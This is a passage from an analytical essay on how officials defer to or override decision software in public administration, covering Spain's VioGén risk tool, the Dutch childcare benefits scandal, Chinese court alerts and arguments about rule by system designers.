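Real officials are rarely so selfish, but there is some evidence that they want protection from blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright studies Kentucky, where bail judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by about 40% in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to judges having less to fear if someone they release on a recommendation goes on to commit a violent crime. So the motive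 that makes Ana's official strict would also make him generous if the software recommended paying.

### VioGén and the 95% figure

The best-known example of deference comes from Spain, where the police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner or former partner will attack her again. It has run since 2007 and had 106,972 active cases on 30 September 2026, according to AIthropology Lab's *Quién carga con la prueba* (2026). An officer fills in a form about the violence, the man and the woman's situation. The software adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level. Each level has its own protection measures, from periodic contact to a permanent guard.

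In 2022 VioGén rated the risk to Lobna Hemid, a woman in Madrid, as low. The police accepted the rating and she went home without further protection. Her husband was released from custody the next day. Seven weeks later he stabbed her to death and killed himself. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) also reports that VioGén has reduced repeat attacks overall.

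The claim that officers keep VioGén's score 95% of the time comes from a 2014 study, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Critics often repeat the figure, and it appears in Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). The ministry has changed both the form and the risk levels since 2014, so the figure describes an earlier version of the system, although Martínez Cristóbal still uses it to describe how the police work today.

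Even for 2014, the figure is hard to interpret. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) presents the officers' trust in the score as automation bias, but an officer who checks carefully will also keep the score whenever he agrees with it. The rules also allow officers to raise the risk level but never lower it. Suppose an officer agrees with 80 of 100 scores, thinks 12 are too high and thinks 8 are too low. If he raises five of the eight, the records will show that he kept 95 scores, although he disagreed with 20 of the 100.

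Under VioGén's one-way rule, an officer can't lower an abuser's risk level and then be blamed for the next attack, as in Martínez Cristóbal's example. Fear of blame should, if anything, lead officers to raise the level, since nobody will then accuse them of protecting the woman too little. Workload is a likelier reason for leaving the score unchanged. A higher level means more protection work for a busy unit and, according to Martínez Cristóbal, an additional report for the officer to write. The Eticas audit cites research suggesting that officers relied on the score more when the pandemic increased their workload.

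Trust may also come from experience. Juan José López-Ossorio, the psychologist who has been in charge of VioGén since its early stages, told ABC News that officers who have used the tool a lot tend to trust it, and that it reduces bias in their subjective judgements. But officers could easily trust it too much if they took a risk level as a measure of danger alone. The designers of an earlier version set its thresholds partly so that the number of women at each level would match the police resources available to protect them.

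### What the VioGén audits and the deaths show

Eticas offered the ministry a free internal audit but never got access to VioGén's data, so it used public court records on women killed by partners and interviews with women who had been through the system, their lawyers and support groups. Eticas says in its summary, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, that 80% of the women it interviewed reported problems with VioGén and only 35% knew their own risk score. A woman who doesn't know that the police have rated her risk as "low" can't tell them which facts they missed.

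The ratings can also be checked roughly against deaths. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, 14 of the 15 women (93%) killed in 2014 after reporting their attacker had a rating of "no appreciable risk" or "low". The audit found that about 94% of all active cases had one of those two ratings in 2015. The similar shares suggest that the ratings did little to pick out the women in mortal danger, but 15 deaths are too few for a firm conclusion, and police protection may have saved some of the women with high ratings. In 2019 the ministry added a separate check for the risk of homicide.

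López Quiroga (2026) reports in *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* that the regional government of Madrid asked for an urgent review of VioGén in October 2026 because only 1% of active cases had a high or extreme rating. The share was already low in 2021, at about 0.85%. Whether it is too low depends on how many of the women are really in danger, which the percentage doesn't show.

The current rules, the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), took effect in June 2025. They abolished the "no appreciable risk" level, partly because some women with that rating were later seriously attacked. They also require officers to tell each woman her risk level and the main reasons for it. The officer formally makes the final decision by agreeing or disagreeing with the system, but can still only raise the level. The protection measures for each level are compulsory and immediate,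 so if the officer does nothing, the software's level determines what protection the woman gets.

The judge and the prosecutor also receive the result in a system-generated report. Judges in the Basque Country, whose police have their own risk questionnaire, receive its results too. AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* points out that a judge may then have to choose between her own view of the danger and a score that the police have already adopted. If the officer merely left the score unchanged and she takes that as a second opinion, she will trust the score more than she should.

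Better overrides would not have helped many of the women killed this year. Partners or former partners had killed 47 women in Spain by 23 November 2026, and in 34 of those cases no earlier complaint or police action had reached a court. Eight of the other 13 women had restraining orders, which their killers broke, according to AIthropology Lab. The interior ministry has since analysed dozens of murders and attempted murders and is preparing a protocol with new risk factors (Borraz, 2026, *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*). The next government will have to introduce it.

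### One change in 170: Poland's job centres

Polish clerks changed the software's result even less often. From 2014, job centres used a computer-based interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. People in the third profile could get very little. Clerks could change the profile but did so in 0.58% of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), written by Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz for the digital-rights group Panoptykon.

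Panoptykon's explanation is that the clerks, like Ana's official, had little time, feared their supervisors' reaction and believed the process was objective. The figure may exaggerate how often they deferred to the software, because a clerk who wanted a different profile could have entered a different answer before the software calculated it, and the statistics would not count that as an override. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the way the government regulated it.

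### Officials who ignore the advice or pick from it

Elsewhere, officials have used software much less than its designers hoped. In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, hoping to divert the lowest-risk quarter of those bound for prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac find that people with high scores received longer sentences and people with low scores shorter ones, but they find no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. The CCC workshop report adds that only some of the judges appeared to use them.

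The judges departed from the score in a consistent way. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raised the score, but the judges continued to treat young defendants leniently. Courts have long regarded the young as less blameworthy, so these judges may have understood the prediction but also taken blameworthiness into account.

Other departures from recommendations are harder to defend. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score and made release without money bail the default for people at low or moderate risk. Albright's earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found that judges overrode this default more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that the law changed judges' decisions at first, but the effect faded as they returned to their old habits. Taken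 with Albright's later study, this means that Kentucky's judges were influenced by recommendations but followed them selectively.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested both tendencies in the Netherlands. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), they describe three experiments in which people decided whether a teacher should keep their job. The participants saw a prediction of the teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that human experts had.

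The first experiment had 605 participants and the second 904. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the experts in either one. In the second, they were more likely to follow a negative prediction when it fitted a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or an expert. The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment neither followed the algorithm more than the experts nor showed this effect of stereotypes. That experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had used an algorithm while wrongly accusing thousands of parents of benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

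Martínez Cristóbal cites this paper when he describes automation bias as a general habit among public employees, although the paper's experiments found no sign of it. The experiments do not, however, prove that officials are immune. The participants had no backlog and no supervisor who would read their reasons. They also had other evidence in front of them, which Ana's official lacks unless he makes a phone call.

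In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners use a risk score when they decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Other evidence seems to have helped them, since they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history. Saxena and Guha cite later studies in which the screeners thought the tool unreliable and reduced its racial disparities by overriding it.

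Spain's police have also ignored software. In 2022, they ran only 3,762 complaints through VeriPol, a program for detecting false robbery reports, although Spain has about 60,000 violent robberies a year. The National Police later stopped using it. Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025) describes a university report that criticized the lack of a protocol for using VeriPol and the lack of information on training. By contrast, police must use VioGén, and its result determines what they do next.

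### When to expect deference

These studies cover different countries and jobs, so they can't isolate a single cause. Staff seem most likely to defer to the software when they must use it, have little other information and face a long queue, especially if its result automatically triggers the next step. Polish profiling had most of these features. Officials are more selective about following a recommendation if they have heard the person's story, hold secure positions or care about something the score leaves out, as Virginia's judges did.

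The same person may do both. Ana's official could accept 38 of his 40 recommendations without reading the files, then override the other two because he liked one claimant's voice and distrusted another's. His acceptance rate would be 95%, but the two overrides would have nothing to do with the facts of the cases. To know how its staff use a tool, an office therefore has to look at which recommendations they reject, as well as how many.

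### When a language model gives the advice

A language model can give reasons for its recommendation, which might help an official spot a mistake or might make the mistake more persuasive. A 2025 trial with doctors in Pakistan supports the second possibility. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases and advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately added errors to the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who received correct advice. All 44 doctors had already completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

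General training was not enough to protect the doctors from bad advice, though the trial was small and its results may not apply to benefits officials. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it shows how much worse the doctors did with bad advice than with good advice, but not whether they would have done better alone.

Overriding a draft decision also takes more work than overriding a score. An official who disagrees with a score can change one entry on the screen, but a referee who disagrees with a six-page draft has to work out where it went wrong and rewrite it, possibly with a hearing due to start in ten minutes. This extra work makes c larger in the formula for Ana's official, so even a referee who feared no blame would have a reason to sign the draft.

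### China: software that also checks the judge

In the other examples, software makes a recommendation and a person decides whether to follow it. Chinese courts have gone further by also using software to identify judges whose decisions look unusual. The recommendations and the checks on judges are both meant to promote what the courts call "similar judgments in similar cases".

The process starts with similar-case recommendation software, which reads the documents in a case, picks out facts such as the charge and the amount of money involved, and shows the judge earlier judgments with similar facts. Since 2020 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, has required judges to search for similar cases in some situations, including when the law is unclear or when a senior judge asks them to. If a party relies on one of the small number of official "guiding cases", the court must say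 in its judgment whether it followed that case and why.

Some courts then compare the judge's draft with the earlier results. Suppose Judge Li is sentencing a woman for theft. The software finds 200 similar thefts with an average sentence of 14 months. Li's draft gives her six months because she stole medicine for her sick mother, a circumstance the software has no category for. The draft is 57% below the average, so if the court has set the limit for deviations at 30%, the software sends an alert. In Suzhou, which adopted such a system early, the alerts were also meant to help court presidents and division heads supervise their judges.

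This adds to the pressure on Li, who now has to explain herself to the person who assesses her work, which she could have avoided by choosing 14 months. Chinese judges are also responsible for the quality of their cases for life, so an unusual judgment that a higher court later finds wrong could harm her career years later. But an alert could also expose a judge who had taken a bribe, or one who was routinely harsher than her colleagues. The comparison doesn't show whether a sentence is unusual because of corruption or mercy, so whether the alert does harm depends on what the division head does after reading Li's reasons.

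In July 2022 the South China Morning Post reported that judges in China had to consult AI in every case and give a written explanation if they rejected its recommendation. But that December the Supreme People's Court said in an opinion on AI in the courts that AI must never replace a judge, however advanced the technology becomes, and that judges remain responsible for their decisions. Under the opinion, users may choose whether to accept AI assistance and may stop using it at any time.

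However, the opinion still allows the alerts. Courts may use AI results as a reference when they supervise and manage trials as well as when they judge cases, and the opinion lists warnings about deviating judgments among the uses that courts should develop. Judge Li may therefore refuse the software's help in deciding a sentence, but the opinion gives her no clear right to stop her superiors from using it to check her decisions.

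Since 2024, rules have required judges in China to search a national database of selected cases and refer to similar ones when they decide. That year, a court in Shenzhen also began using more capable software, a language model that helps judges at 85 steps of a case, including drafting judgments. Some Chinese scholars have complained that systems for finding similar cases recommended irrelevant judgments, which would give judges a good reason to ignore the recommendations.

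*What Happens When “Your Honor” Is a Robot?* (Mystal, 2026), an opinion piece in The Nation, says the Chinese government claims that AI adjudicates millions of cases a year. It adds that AI-judged cases in Beijing take an average of 40 days, with hearings of 37 minutes, and that litigants accept 98% of the rulings without appeal. If software decides those cases alone, that violates the 2022 opinion. The figures don't show whether it does, because a human judge working online with standard forms could be just as quick, and people may decline to appeal for many reasons. More useful evidence would be how often judges change a draft after receiving an alert, and how often supervisors let an unusual sentence stand.

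## Who sets the rules when software applies them

A Chinese court that sets its alert threshold at 30% makes a decision that affects every theft case before any judge hears one. At a threshold of 60%, Judge Li's lenient sentence, 57% below the average, would not have triggered an alert. Whoever picks the threshold also exercises discretion, over thousands of people they never meet. Much of the research on this kind of discretion comes from the Netherlands, where a childcare benefits scandal later showed how much harm central decisions can do.

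### From the counter to the computer system

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that the decisions and routines of welfare workers, police officers and others who deal directly with the public "effectively become the public policies they carry out". For example, if the law limits benefits to people who are "actively seeking work" and a clerk accepts two phone calls a week as enough, then two calls a week is the requirement for everyone she serves.

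Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how computers changed the work of street-level officials. Before computers, the staff who decided Dutch student grants knew many of the applicants and sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on. They also decided that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could pay for his own education.

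The grants office began using computers in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s, officials mostly pressed a button to accept the decision the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. Later even the typists began to disappear, because students entered their own data. Bovens and Zouridis divide this history into three levels:

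| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work of the computer | Storing records | Assessing cases | Deciding cases and sending out the results |
| Human involvement in individual cases | Full | Partial | None, unless someone objects |
| Most important staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Officials' discretion | Ample | Little | None |

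Dutch speeding fines changed faster. Until 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign had been missing. Under the new system, a camera photographed the number plate and a computer sent out a fixed fine. Bovens and Zouridis report that the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign. At first the agency that collected the fines did not print its phone number on the notices.

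Ana's official, like most people who use recommendation systems, works in a screen-level office, but such an office can also decide many cases without him. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, report that a computer made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and handled about 90% of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. Staff handled the rest, most of which the software had selected for them.

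The designers of these systems have to turn laws into instructions a computer can follow, and a law's wording often allows more than one version. The team behind the student finance software, for example, had to decide how the rules on travel expenses worked, and an administrative court later rejected its interpretation. A street-level official who made the same mistake would have affected only her own applicants.

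Zouridis and colleagues point out that designers formally need a minister or senior manager to approve each new application or link between databases. At the traffic-fine agency, a small group of developers worked in a separate building and regularly brought ideas to the management. The managers could refuse, but they were choosing among options the developers had thought of. This account applies to large offices that apply detailed rules to thousands of similar cases, and the researchers do not extend it to schools or social work.

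### Political choices in technical settings

A risk score involves more choices than a written rule. Someone has to decide what the software should predict. An office that wants to find "fraud" could train its model on convictions, claims that staff refused or all overpayments, including honest mistakes, and each option would put different people under suspicion. Someone also has to choose the data. Using a claimant's postcode may improve the predictions slightly while making life harder for every honest person in a poor district.

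In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that experts can't settle such questions neutrally. Statistics can measure a disparity between two groups, but how far to correct it is a question of values. Treating that question as technical hides the disagreement from the public without resolving it.

Using software to apply rules can make the results harder to fight. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) compares American credit scoring with the older practice of redlining, in which lenders refused to lend in whole neighbourhoods, mostly poor and Black. Anyone could see redlining on a map, and neighbours could protest together. Credit scoring gives each person a separate number, so people turned down under the same formula may never discover what they have in common.

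The threshold is the easiest of these choices to write down. Let p be the probability that a claimant is a fraudster, C1 the cost of a false accusation and C2 the cost of a missed fraud. Flagging the claimant has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, because she may be honest. Leaving her alone has an expected cost of p × C2. Flagging her is the cheaper option when

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

This applies the reasoning behind the test for stopping Martin's money to everyone in advance. If a false accusation is four times as bad as a missed fraud, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%. If it is a quarter as bad, the threshold is 20%.

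Suppose an office receives 10,000 claims and scores them with a well-calibrated model. The model gives 9,000 claims a score of 5%, 800 a score of 30% and 200 a score of 85%.

| Threshold | People flagged | Honest people flagged | Frauds missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 30 | 690 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 590 | 450 |

Lowering the threshold from 80% to 20% catches 240 more frauds and puts 560 more honest people under suspicion, without changing the model or its accuracy. An engineer can calculate this table, but engineering training doesn't help with choosing between the two thresholds.

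The formula can also be used to work out from a threshold how the two errors are weighed. Ana's office refers everyone above 25%, which makes sense only if a missed fraud is three times as bad as a false accusation. A minister may believe that, but quite possibly nobody in the office has ever compared the two. A manager may have picked 25% because it produces about as many files as the staff can check, much as the designers of VioGén fitted its risk levels partly to police resources. In that case, the staff budget has determined how much weight a false accusation gets relative to a missed fraud.

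C1, the harm done by flagging an honest claimant, also depends on what the office does after the software flags someone. A phone call takes ten minutes of her time, but a stopped payment may mean she loses her flat. Suppose an office chooses a low threshold because a flag only leads to a call, and a different manager later decides to stop payments before asking any questions. The threshold is now too low, even though nobody has changed the software.

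### Who comes first

When a public body does not have enough of a resource for everyone, it also has to decide how to turn scores or categories into a queue. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares strict ranking, which serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next, with weighting, which gives each category a fixed share.

Suppose a city has 50 homes for 1,000 people in shelters, 400 in families and 600 single. If families rank first, they get all 50 homes, so each person in a family has a 12.5% chance of getting one and each single person has no chance. If the city instead reserves 70% of the homes for families, the chances are 8.75% for each person in a family and 2.5% for each single person. Under both rules, the city puts families first and assesses everyone in the same way.

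Moon and Guha apply the two methods to shelter data from a large North American city in October 2024, assuming that 5% of people get housing. Under strict ranking, 5.5% of refugee claimants and 4.4% of other people would get housing. The rule does not mention refugees, but more of them are in families. An official might dismiss the gap of 1.1 percentage points, but a single man waiting for housing might notice that a refugee claimant's chance is 26% higher. With the 70/30 split, that relative gap falls to 13%.

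These figures show that an official can change who gets a home without making any prediction more or less accurate. They don't show what happened to anyone in that city, because the split is arbitrary and the model is much simpler than a real housing office. Moon and Guha do not want to abolish priorities, and a lottery would ignore that some people need a home more urgently than others. But a city council should know that it is choosing between these methods, since it might otherwise leave the choice to whoever writes the code.

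### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents who work or study can receive a benefit that covers part of the cost of registered childcare, up to 96% for those on low incomes. The tax authority pays the money in advance, based on the parents' estimates, and settles the account later. About 583,000 households received the benefit when the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated it in 2020.

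In 2013 the public learned that a gang had brought people into the Netherlands to register for benefits, collect the money and leave, and politicians demanded action. From that year, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare claims. The model estimated the risk that a claim was inaccurate, whether through fraud or an honest mistake. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and people without it received higher scores.

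A high score immediately suspended the payments and sent the file to an official who could not see what had produced the score. Parents who asked which document was missing often got no answer. The tax authority also had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to pay for itself. In terms of the threshold formula, a false accusation cost the authority almost nothing and could even count as income, so it had little reason to be careful about whom it accused.

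Investigations usually became ruinous because of the tax authority's "all or nothing" approach, which required parents to repay their whole allowance if they couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the costs. Suppose Nadia, a nurse with a Moroccan passport, has childcare costs of €12,000 a year. She is entitled to 80% of them, so the state advances her €9,600 and she pays the other €2,400. She can prove only €2,000 of that, because she gave the childminder the last €400 in cash. If the authority disallowed only that €400, she would owe 80% of it, or €320. Under "all or nothing", she would owe the whole €9,600. The authority could go back five years, so if she had paid €400 in cash each year, she could owe €48,000.

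Another rule made such debts harder to pay. If the authority had labelled a parent a fraudster and claimed back more than €3,000, it automatically recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" and refused to let her pay in instalments. Nadia would owe far more than €3,000 under the authority's repayment rule, but far less if repayment were proportionate. Parents on low incomes tended to owe the most because they had received the most.

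DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple whose debt grew from €30,000 to €170,000 as penalties mounted. The authorities took their two young daughters into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, though the figure does not show how many would have stayed at home without the debts.

Officials had much more freedom to be strict with these parents than to be lenient, like the Spanish police officers who can only raise a risk level. An official could label a parent a fraudster over a small error. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), an analysis by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, reports that internal instructions from 2013 apparently told staff not to assist these parents. Some case managers warned their superiors about the effects, but senior managers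 either ignored the warnings or never received them.

### What the algorithm did and what the law did

People often call this an algorithmic scandal, and Social Europe's *When Algorithms Undermine Democracy* (2025) ranks it among the worst in Europe. Although Amnesty International's report is about the algorithm, it calls the model a small but important aspect of what happened. One way to separate the causes is to change one part of Nadia's case at a time.

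| | Nadia's risk score | Her debt for one year if an official finds the missing €400 |
|---|---|---|
| The system as it was | Higher because of her nationality | €9,600 |
| Without nationality in the model | Lower | €9,600 |
| With proportionate repayment | Higher because of her nationality | €320 |

The model influenced which parents were investigated, and it discriminated in doing so, but it did not determine how much they had to repay. If the model had been perfectly fair, a different group of parents would have faced the same repayment rule.

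A special anti-fraud team also selected people without using the model. It followed up tips from staff about childminding agencies and other suspected organizers of fraud, then stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents. It worked from a guess that 80% of these parents were guilty. In its best-known case, which affected 232 families, investigators eventually found no fraud.

According to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the odds that the risk model would select someone of foreign descent in 2014 were about 8 times those for other recipients. For the anti-fraud team, the ratio was about 16. These ratios don't separate the effect of nationality itself from that of income or other factors. But they give no reason to think that parents would have been safer if the authority had relied on its staff's suspicions alone.

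The repayment rule came from a 2005 statute. Under Article 26, a parent whose benefit came out lower than her advance "shall owe the entire amount of the recovery". This can mean that she must repay all of the excess, but it leaves open how large the excess is. Parliament also left out a workable hardship clause, despite a warning from its legal advisers. The Venice Commission concludes that the text did not force the tax authority to take the whole year's money. In 2009 the government's own lawyer advised the authority to reduce the benefit of parents who had not paid their share and then assess each case individually, but the authority chose the harsher reading of the statute.

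Judges could have stopped this. Some parents won in the lower courts, but the tax authority appealed to the Council of State, the highest administrative court for these cases, which upheld the all-or-nothing approach. The Council did not rule that repayment had to be proportionate until 23 October 2019. In DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), the law professor Bert Marseille says the court had no obligation to approve demands for €10,000 over an error of €10. The judges may not have had all the relevant information, since the authority seems to have kept its general instructions out of the case files.

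A Dutch parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. A second inquiry by the House of Representatives, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), found failures in all three branches of the state. The cabinet and parliament had made bad laws, agencies had broken the law, and courts had failed to protect people. The second committee particularly criticized members of parliament for passing the laws and then, along with journalists, pushing for a tougher line on fraud. It also warned that the underlying patterns remained.

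The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million for using personal data in ways that broke European privacy law (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

It is still unclear how many families the state wronged. Between 2012 and 2019 the tax authority accused 25,000 to 35,000 people of malice or gross negligence. A later review found 94% of these accusations unjustified, but that figure includes cases in which officials had failed to record a reason or tell the parents what it was, so the share of people who were innocent may be lower. The government has since compensated 44,000 people, many of them with at least €30,000. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) describes a newspaper investigation in which insiders said at least 20,000 recipients were never victims. The finance ministry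 replied that it could not give a number without reassessing every file.

Both errors came from applying a general rule instead of examining each case. The tax authority assumed that parents with incomplete records were cheating. Under the compensation scheme, officials assumed that parents who said they had received no warning letter were telling the truth, although the state had records of letters it had sent. The second assumption was much kinder, and officials were afraid of treating parents unfairly again, but somebody still made that choice in advance for thousands of people.

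Dutch agencies still use data to select people for fraud checks. In May 2026, a state commission on discrimination recommended halting this profiling until safeguards are in place, NL Times reported.

### Private suppliers and secret code

The Dutch tax authority answered to a minister, but when a public body buys its software, a company may make some of the choices. The company can treat the code as a trade secret, which the law protects from disclosure, so the public body may be unable to publish the rules it applies, or even to read them. In Arkansas, it took a lawsuit to reveal that a vendor's version of the home care algorithm did not properly account for diabetes.

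A Swedish dispute shows how secrecy can keep people from challenging software that affects them. A system for assigning children to schools misplaced thousands of them, and the local government refused to release the code. According to Social Europe, it argued that the people suing had not proved that they needed the code, which they could hardly do without seeing it. The public authority itself withheld the code, and the account does not attribute the refusal to a supplier's trade secret. The problem would be worse if a supplier owned the code, because the authority could then truthfully say that it had no right to release it. Sweden has had a law on public access to official records since 1766, and the article's two Swedish writers worry that commercial software is putting even basic government work beyond that law's reach.

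Suppliers can also choose which tests to publicize. Narayanan writes that companies selling automated hiring tools advertise bias audits, but he knows of no company that has let independent researchers check whether its tool predicts job performance. A tool that picked applicants at random could pass a bias audit. A welfare office that bought a fraud model because it passed such an audit would know little about whether the model finds fraud.

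An office that uses a language model depends on its supplier in a new way, because the company may replace the model every few months. In the war crimes experiment, Gemini 3 Pro's decisions were much further from the judges' than GPT-4o's. A court that switched between these models to save money could change the outcome of appeals even though the law had not changed. The court would need the right to test each new version on its own cases and to keep the old one until the tests were finished.

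### The case for central rules

In the old grants office that designers replaced, the girl who could supposedly sew had no published rule to challenge, and her brother's larger grant was in a different file. Officials could also look out of the window to see who came by car, which a computer does not do. Zouridis and colleagues conclude that automation has made large offices faster and in many respects more equitable, but less able to respond to unusual cases. *Digital discretion*, a review of research on computers and front-line officials, similarly suggests that the change can strengthen ethical and democratic values while weakening professional ones and the relationship between officials and the public.

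A central rule is also easier to inspect than the habits of 500 officials. Bovens and Zouridis proposed in 2002 that agencies put their decision trees and checklists online, so that people could check their own cases and campaigners could question the designers. An office can also test a rule before using it. If the Dutch tax authority had tested its system on Nadia's case, it would have seen a missing €400 produce a debt of €9,600. Investigators could establish that the risk model used nationality because it was among the inputs, but it is much harder to prove what an individual official thinks when he reads a foreign name.

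Finally, one correction can help everyone. When the court rejected the designers' reading of the travel expenses rule, the grants office could change it for all students. Errors can spread just as widely. Robodebt's averaging affected hundreds of thousands of people because it was a single formula, and the Dutch all-or-nothing rule lasted for years after the government's lawyer had suggested a milder approach.

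These advantages depend on someone being able to find the rule. In the child benefit and tax systems that Zouridis and colleagues describe, programmers had added to old software for so long that even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of it. Past decisions were also hard to correct. If an office withdrew a decision that the system had stored as a code, it sometimes could not delete the code and could only attach a note that it was wrong. Other agencies might already have based their own decisions on that code.

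Partly automated offices may combine the drawbacks of manual and automated decision-making. Bovens and Zouridis cite a Dutch study from 2000 which found that the legal quality of decisions rose sharply when software fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the software gave only partial support, because officials relied on it too heavily for the rest. This evidence is old and concerns rule-based programs, but the description fits many offices that use recommendation systems today.

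Dutch politicians approved the new laws and the computer budgets that turned the grants office into a system-level bureaucracy. According to Bovens and Zouridis, the politicians never openly debated whether they wanted one.

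## Whether rule by system designers amounts to dictatorship

The designers of the Dutch student grants system decided how the travel expenses rule worked for every applicant, until a court overruled them. They had a lot of power for unelected people, but hardly anyone would call them dictators. Critics who speak of "technocratic dictatorship" therefore have to show more than that designers make important choices. Political theorists were arguing about rule by experts long before governments had computers, and their arguments help identify what else the critics need to show.

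### Four arguments against rule by experts

Suppose Elena, a new welfare minister, has promised voters that the office will stop withholding money from people like Ana. She asks the head of the data team to raise the threshold from 25% to 35%. He replies that this would cost the department a tenth of what it saves by catching fraud. Elena can't check his figure, so she drops the idea.

The German sociologist Max Weber described Elena's position a century ago. He thought modern states needed trained officials, but in *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, he compared a politician facing such officials to an amateur facing experts. He also thought officials protect their advantage by keeping what they know secret. Weber wanted parliament to have the power to question officials and inspect their files. A committee with that power could make the data team show Elena its calculation.

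The philosopher Jürgen Habermas would have objected to the data team's figure even if it was correct. In the 1960s he argued that governments increasingly present political questions as technical ones, and that the public then stops discussing them. The figure includes the fraud the office would miss but not the rent that honest claimants would lose. Leaving out the rent is a political choice, though it looks like part of the arithmetic. Habermas also criticized the idea, which he traced to Weber, that politicians choose the goals and experts only find the means. People often don't know what they want until they learn what is possible, so he thought experts, politicians and the public had to keep talking to each other. Elena might set a different goal if someone told her the office could phone claimants before stopping their money.

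In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl argues against "guardianship", or rule by a small group chosen for its knowledge and virtue, as in Plato's *Republic*. Its defenders compare it to obeying a doctor, but Dahl answers that a patient can refuse the treatment or change doctors, so she keeps the power to take back the decision she delegated. He also doubts that anyone is qualified to be a guardian, because governing requires moral judgement as well as technical knowledge. The head of a data team may be an excellent statistician but have no special insight into how bad it is to be evicted. Even wise guardians might become selfish once nobody could remove them.

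The philosopher David Estlund concedes more to the experts than Dahl does. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, sets out the argument that Estlund wants to resist:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, whatever procedure produces them.
2. Some people know better than others which decisions these are.
3. Decisions are therefore more likely to be legitimate if those people have the authority to make them.

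Estlund is willing to grant the first two claims but rejects the third. A dietitian may know exactly what you should eat, but she has no right to lock your fridge. Estlund holds that power over people needs a justification they can understand and could reasonably accept, and that knowing better is not enough. Choosing the experts is also a problem. If a country gave extra votes to people with university degrees, it would favour the social groups that get most of the degrees, along with whatever biases they have.

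### The threat of algocracy

Danaher adapts Estlund's argument to software. The "algocracy" he describes comes from people adopting algorithms for good reasons, since they are often faster and more accurate, and not from computers seizing power. But he argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can understand them and take part in them, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. He concludes that this reliance threatens the legitimacy of government.

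Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse as an example. People used to store similar goods together, so anyone could find the books. Amazon's software instead puts each item wherever there is space, which saves room and time but leaves very different products side by side. The workers understand the purpose of the system, yet they can't find anything without its directions. Danaher fears that public offices could end up like this by adding one useful program after another.

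He would not be satisfied if Ana's office told her only that its software finds claims likely to be fraudulent. He argues that she doesn't need to read every line of code, but she must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind the result. Trade secrets and official secrecy often prevent such scrutiny. Machine-learning models also develop rules that their programmers can't easily explain, and a new program usually depends on many older ones.

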